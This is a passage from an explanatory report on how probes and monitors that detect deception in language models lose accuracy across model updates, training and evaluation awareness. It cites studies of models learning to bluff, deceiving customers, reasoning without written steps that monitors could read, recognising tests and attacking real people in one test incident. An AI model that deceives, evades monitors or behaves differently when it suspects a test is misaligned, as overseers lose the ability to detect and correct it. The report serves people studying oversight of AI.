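| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | 0.979 | 0.975 |
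| Phi-3 to Phi-3.5 | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

The first two rows use a different collection of requests from the others, so their levels can't be compared with the rest, but the changes within each row can. In the bottom row, a single minor update halved recall. Across the 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%.

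AUROC barely moved in any of them. If an update adds the same amount δ to the activations for every text, the probe's scores all change by w·δ. The ranking of the texts, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but some texts can cross the threshold. If the scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them sits 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations makes it flag 15%. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores.

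This failure is much milder than the one authorship detectors had with GPT-5, and it is easy to repair. In nine of the comparisons, Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless requests and no new harmful ones, and the false positive rate returned almost exactly to 1%. The owner of a deception monitor could do the same with honest responses, which are plentiful, but the failure would persist if the owner never reset the threshold.

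Probes don't always rank examples as well after the model they monitor is updated. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals. Storing the model's weights less precisely, a common way to save money, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for private information were affected most and those for refusals least.

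Duan could usually recover the lost ranking with a mathematical map, fitted without labels, from the new model's activations to the old model's. The map repaired all 111 cases that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that such maps often left the false positive rate far from its target, so a developer would still have to check the threshold.

Two studies tracked frozen probes while models underwent reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), this training taught models to bluff. The probe, built before the training, was designed to detect whether a question was answerable from the information given. On the harder version of the task, its AUROC was still between 0.895 and 0.953 on models that had learned to bluff. On the easier version, answerable questions scored an average of 22 to 27 after training, and unanswerable ones 2 to 13.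 The two groups were still distinct, but the original cutoff classed any score above zero as answerable, so it misclassified the typical unanswerable question.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a loss that was harder to repair. As a model was trained on a coding task, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a newly fitted probe reached only 0.792. That probe was also unrelated to deception.

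#### Old examples and new activations

A developer that needs a new probe for a new model can reuse its old labelled transcripts. It runs them through the new model, records the activations and trains a new probe on them, which is far quicker than waiting for victims to report new scams. Other models wrote nearly all the transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, and the probes still worked on the monitored models.

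*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a different kind of probe on transcripts from a model other than the one that wrote its training examples. A probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's transcripts scored 0.897 on another model's transcripts, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on that model's own. When the two models were swapped, the difference was at most 0.012. The premise that labelled examples come from older models is therefore true, but using them may not lower scores much, provided that someone refits the probe. Hollinsworth's transcripts are mostly artificial, though, and only 5.5% include any written reasoning. A new kind of lie in real use might not resemble any of them.

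### What the developer's control is worth

An AI developer can change the model that deceives as well as the detector, whereas an email provider can improve only its filters. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a simulated customer-support model knew that a product was defective and sometimes denied it. A second model, the monitor, read the support model's private reasoning and judged whether it planned to deceive the customer. After the support model was trained further, the monitor's recall rose from 38.6% to 92.6% in scenarios where deception occurred both before and after that training. The monitor and its instructions stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in the support model.

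The same power can also make a monitor less accurate if the monitor's results influence training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fixed probe can stop detecting the signal under such training, while a newly fitted one still detects it. Training pressure can also be accidental, as in several cases Hollinsworth and colleagues cite in which developers applied it to a model's written reasoning.

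The developer therefore partly decides whether this premise holds. A company that keeps a monitor out of training avoids putting direct pressure on the model to evade it, whereas an email provider can't stop attackers from adapting to its filter. Some indirect pressure may remain, because a company that releases only the models its monitor doesn't flag is also selecting for deception the monitor misses.

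Access to written reasoning is also becoming less useful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as describing "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

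Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads written reasoning could therefore lose recall on a new model, even if that model deceives no more often or cleverly than the old one, because less of the deception appears in the text. A probe doesn't need the text, but it has to work on the new model's activations.

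### When the model suspects a test

A developer's greatest advantage over an email provider is probably that it can retest a monitor before each release. To measure recall, the developer needs examples of deceptive behaviour, and it usually gets them by putting the model in artificial situations. These tests are informative only if the model behaves in them roughly as it would in real use.

On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, an account of its pre-release work on models. In one pre-release test, 凤凰网科技 reports, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model can consider that possibility without believing it, and a cautious model might also consider it in real use, but there were very few test runs in which the question didn't come up.

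Let a be the share of a test's deceptive responses in which the model suspects a test. If the monitor catches a share r₁ of those and r₂ of the rest, then

measured recall = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂.

Suppose the model suspected a test when it told 96% of the lies (a = 0.96). Measured recall would be only four percentage points lower if the monitor missed every lie told without suspicion than if it caught them all. The test therefore provides almost no information about r₂, the monitor's recall on those lies, which matters most if models in real use rarely suspect a test.

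Estimates of how long a monitor stays accurate can also be distorted because a, the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, changes between models. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of lies when the model suspects a test (r₁) and 60% when it doesn't (r₂), perhaps because a model that suspects a test treats the scenario as a game and lies more openly. If an old model suspects a test half the time, measured recall is 77.5%. If a new model does so 96% of the time, measured recall is 93.6%. The monitor seems to have improved by 16 points, although neither r₁ nor r₂ has changed. If suspicion made lies harder to catch instead, the same increase in a would make the monitor seem to have become less accurate.

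Nobody has published the figures needed to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised tests so often that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

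A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave well, which leaves few lies for measuring a monitor's recall. If the monitor catches nine of ten deceptive responses, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With samples this small, a developer could easily miss a 20-point decline in recall between two releases.

Tests remain useful for finding failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model attacked real people during an AISI test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says the setting is simulated. By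 the same logic, a lie that a monitor misses in a test is good evidence of a gap, though catching one there is weaker evidence that the monitor would do so in real use.

Developers could get around the problem by keeping dated records of deception discovered in real use, such as through users' complaints or later investigations, and running an unchanged monitor on the records from each model release. These records would serve the same purpose as the dated email samples that researchers used for spam. The cases would be few, and Smith and colleagues warn that natural examples are often at least as hard to label as artificial ones. However, the recorded cases would come from situations with fewer signs of a test.
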